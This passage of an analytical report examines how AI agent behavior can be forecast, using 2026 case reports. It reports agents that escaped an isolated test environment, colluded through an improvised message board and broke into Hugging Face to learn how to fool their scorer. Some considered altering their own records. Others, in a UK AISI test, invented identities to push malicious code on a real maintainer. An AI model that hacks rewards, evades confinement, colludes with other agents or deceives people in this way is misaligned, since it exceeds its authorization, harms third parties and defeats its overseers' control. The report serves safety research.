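An easier problem is to measure a trained model in one area and forecast its behavior in another. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then tested them on others. They found that the two rates follow a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

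where $p$ is the share of answers that fit the persona and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.8 for medical and home-repair advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time, and a model at 84% on medicine would be at 62% on repairs.

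To test this, they fitted the line on four models and forecast the fifth. For unsafe answers, half of the forecasts accounted for at least 67% of the variation. For sycophantic answers, half accounted for at least 94%. The relationship can change with training differences that the persona's name doesn't reveal. When the researchers updated only the last three layers of a model, unsafe behavior usually spread less than when they updated only the first three. Two models could therefore be equally unsafe on medicine but differ in how unsafe they are on repairs.

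*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains one model to forecast another's behavior. The forecaster did better than GPT-5.4 on a type of question that the forecaster had not been trained on. Rare failures are harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. The typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for one small model and by a factor of 246 for a model 27 times as large. Across eleven models, however, size was not generally related to how forecastable they were.

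OpenAI has tested forecasts of a model's misbehavior against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model, then counted the misbehavior in those replies. They made no assumption about the model's goals. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results from actual use.

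When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method forecast the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But many rates hardly changed, and over all 20 kinds of misbehavior the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

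They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the tools available to the model. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the error in their worst forecast from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. The users' requests had changed much less than the environment in which the model answered them.

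## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in two separate cybersecurity tests took actions their testers had not authorized, using options the testers had not expected. Neither test was designed to study goals, so the events are best read as case reports. Investigators inferred the agents' motives afterwards from what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

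### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure the ability to attack software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, but meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. On July 8, agents improvised a message board, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

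OpenAI let three researchers examine the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

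### What the wish for a high score explains

The obvious description of these agents is that they wanted a high score. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted that they would cheat on tasks they couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the test included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

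The same goal explains why at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in altering records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

The coarse goal is less helpful in explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in the company's datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They kept going because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the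 scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Someone who knew how the scorer worked and that the agents wanted a high score would have expected them to do that and stop. To forecast the attack, that person would also have needed to know about the agents' false belief, just as someone forecasting the delivery robot's route needs to know about its faulty map.

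### How firmly the records support a motive

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
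| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the first two motives. The analysis labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the labels carefully. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

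The agents' behavior is better evidence than the labels. Once an agent had the flag, it had a reason to continue if it was worried about a further check, but not if the flag was all it wanted. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection to the programs in their tasks. This suggests that the attack was a means to an end for that agent, but it doesn't show how much each of the other motives mattered.

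### Helping other agents, and refusing to

Some agents ran experiments that could crash their own runs but might teach the others how to cheat. This would be unexpected if each agent wanted only a high score for itself. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would reject their work anyway. One of them still had a very large budget for further work and hesitated before agreeing to end its run. Another agent deleted its experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

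A forecaster would therefore have needed to know how much the agents valued helping others compared with completing their own tasks. OpenAI believes the unauthorized cooperation developed from training in which agents work together through an official tool. The agents' willingness to end a run also fits Bostrom's caveat about software that can copy itself.

Knowing the coarse goal also doesn't help much in predicting which agents would join the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, presumably with much the same interest in scoring well. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading joined it. A forecaster who gave every agent a 0.035 probability of joining would have had 4.84 bits of surprise for each one that did. If the forecaster had instead given 0.9 to agents known to be on the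 board at that time, the surprise would have been 0.15 bits for each of them that joined.

That comparison does not show that the board caused agents to join. Agents often found the board because they were stuck on impossible tasks and searching for ways to cheat, so they may already have been more likely to attack. OpenAI found that participation could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. The investigators' main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so it contained no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks and budgets but never found it.

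Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. Others refused only particular actions, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been *social engineering* (manipulating people to gain access). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted a high score could not have predicted which actions they would refuse.

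### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

In the second case, agents did use social engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

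AISI's figures for each model give these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, made by Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The Record reports that AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. The review therefore covered the runs in which nothing went wrong, which the Hugging Face transcripts do not include.

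AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task it had set, but all the runs had the same kind of task, so the goal alone cannot explain why agents took unsanctioned action in only 10 of them. A forecaster who assumed that a determined agent would do whatever it took, and gave unsanctioned action a probability of 0.99, would have averaged 6.10 bits of surprise per run. One who considered such action practically excluded, and gave it 0.001, would have averaged 0.82 bits. Forecasts using the overall rate of 8.2% would have averaged 0.41 bits, and forecasts using each model's own rate would have averaged 0.31. These last two forecasts use rates taken from the same runs, so their accuracy on new runs is unknown.

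The model clearly mattered, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so a single agent's decision may have contributed to several of the ten cases.

The instructions differed too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the agents' behavior, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. To estimate the mistake's effect, a forecaster would need to know how many clean runs also had it, and AISI's summary doesn't give that number.

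The agents' beliefs about whether the setting was real may also have affected their behavior. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent reasoned that the public website it was using was probably real, yet apparently decided that the developers were part of the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about AISI's technical report, notes that this agent chose the software project because it mistakenly thought the project was connected to its task. An agent willing to deceive fictional people might not be willing to deceive real ones. AISI says its evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

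### What the testers had ruled out

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, reporting tests of what it can do and how it tends to behave. It can support three kinds of exclusion. The first is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, for example because it scores below a *capability threshold*, the level at which the developer has said stronger safeguards will be required. The second is that the model lacks a dangerous goal. The third and weakest is that tests found no sign of the goal or the behavior.

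If a model were unable to attack computer systems, that would support a forecast of its behavior whatever its goal was. OpenAI and AISI could not rely on this, because they ran these tests to measure that ability. A capability level below a developer's threshold would not have been enough either, because a model too weak for the worst attacks on the developer's list can still be capable of others.

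AISI came closer to assuming that the models lacked the inclination. It did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had also accepted the risks of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as capabilities improved. AISI had not separately tested how the models would behave in this situation.

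OpenAI relied mainly on confining the agents to an isolated environment. It had tested the environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. As with the robot kept out of a crowded lift, the forecast of their behavior depended on the restriction holding.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In May, agents in training had already used the same service to leave one another notes and had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations, so a lack of alerts from them would not have been evidence of good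 behavior.

Even a careful assessment of a released model could have missed the problem. After the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Suppose agents attack in 5% of runs without those instructions and software, and in 0.05% of runs with them. Someone who ran the ChatGPT version 1,000 times would have a 61% chance of seeing no attacks. A report that the tests found none would be true, but it would poorly predict how agents behave in the other setup.

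In the AISI figures, the five other models did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs, but a sample this small can exclude little. If the runs were independent and had the same underlying rate of unsanctioned behavior, that rate could still have been as high as 6.6%, at 95% confidence.

Knowing in advance that the agents had no malice would not have helped testers much either. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI also said there was no malicious intent. Ruling out malice would have removed one reason to expect an attack, but the agents would still have had a reason to break in, because doing so could improve their scores. Omohundro's argument about harmless goals leaves that possibility open.

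### Forecasts available before July

The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials fits Omohundro's 2008 forecast that capable systems would seek resources, but that forecast doesn't cover how many agents would act this way or when.

More specific evidence was available by May 2026. According to a URIBurner summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks lasting eight hours or more. A reader could have used this to predict cheating on ExploitGym's long tasks, but would have needed further reasoning to predict that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

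OpenAI's own records would have supported a better forecast. OpenAI found that the research model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this became more frequent during one of the training runs. Serious unauthorized communication between agents also increased. As with Brown and Young's maze agents, the training history contained information about which means the model would favor. But OpenAI discovered these trends only after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from it.

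The simplest forecast was that the agents would build another message board. OpenAI erased the old one when it replaced the affected service on July 6, and it resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents had built a new board by the end of July 8. Someone who knew about the old board could have predicted this without deciding whether the agents wanted answers, information about the scorer or one another's help.

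Even so, the scale of the attack surprised one of the three investigators, a specialist who titled an essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. AISI also says it did not anticipate how extensive and severe its agents' actions would be. Willison called those agents' attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters, but he said so only after the event.

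The public record lacks some of the evidence needed to improve on these forecasts. OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. That period ended on July 13, six days before the company detected the suspicious activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun it with solvable tasks, with a correct description of the scorer, or without a message board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists further questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the agents would have done worse things in other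 circumstances. AISI says it intends to work with METR on an independent review of its own case.
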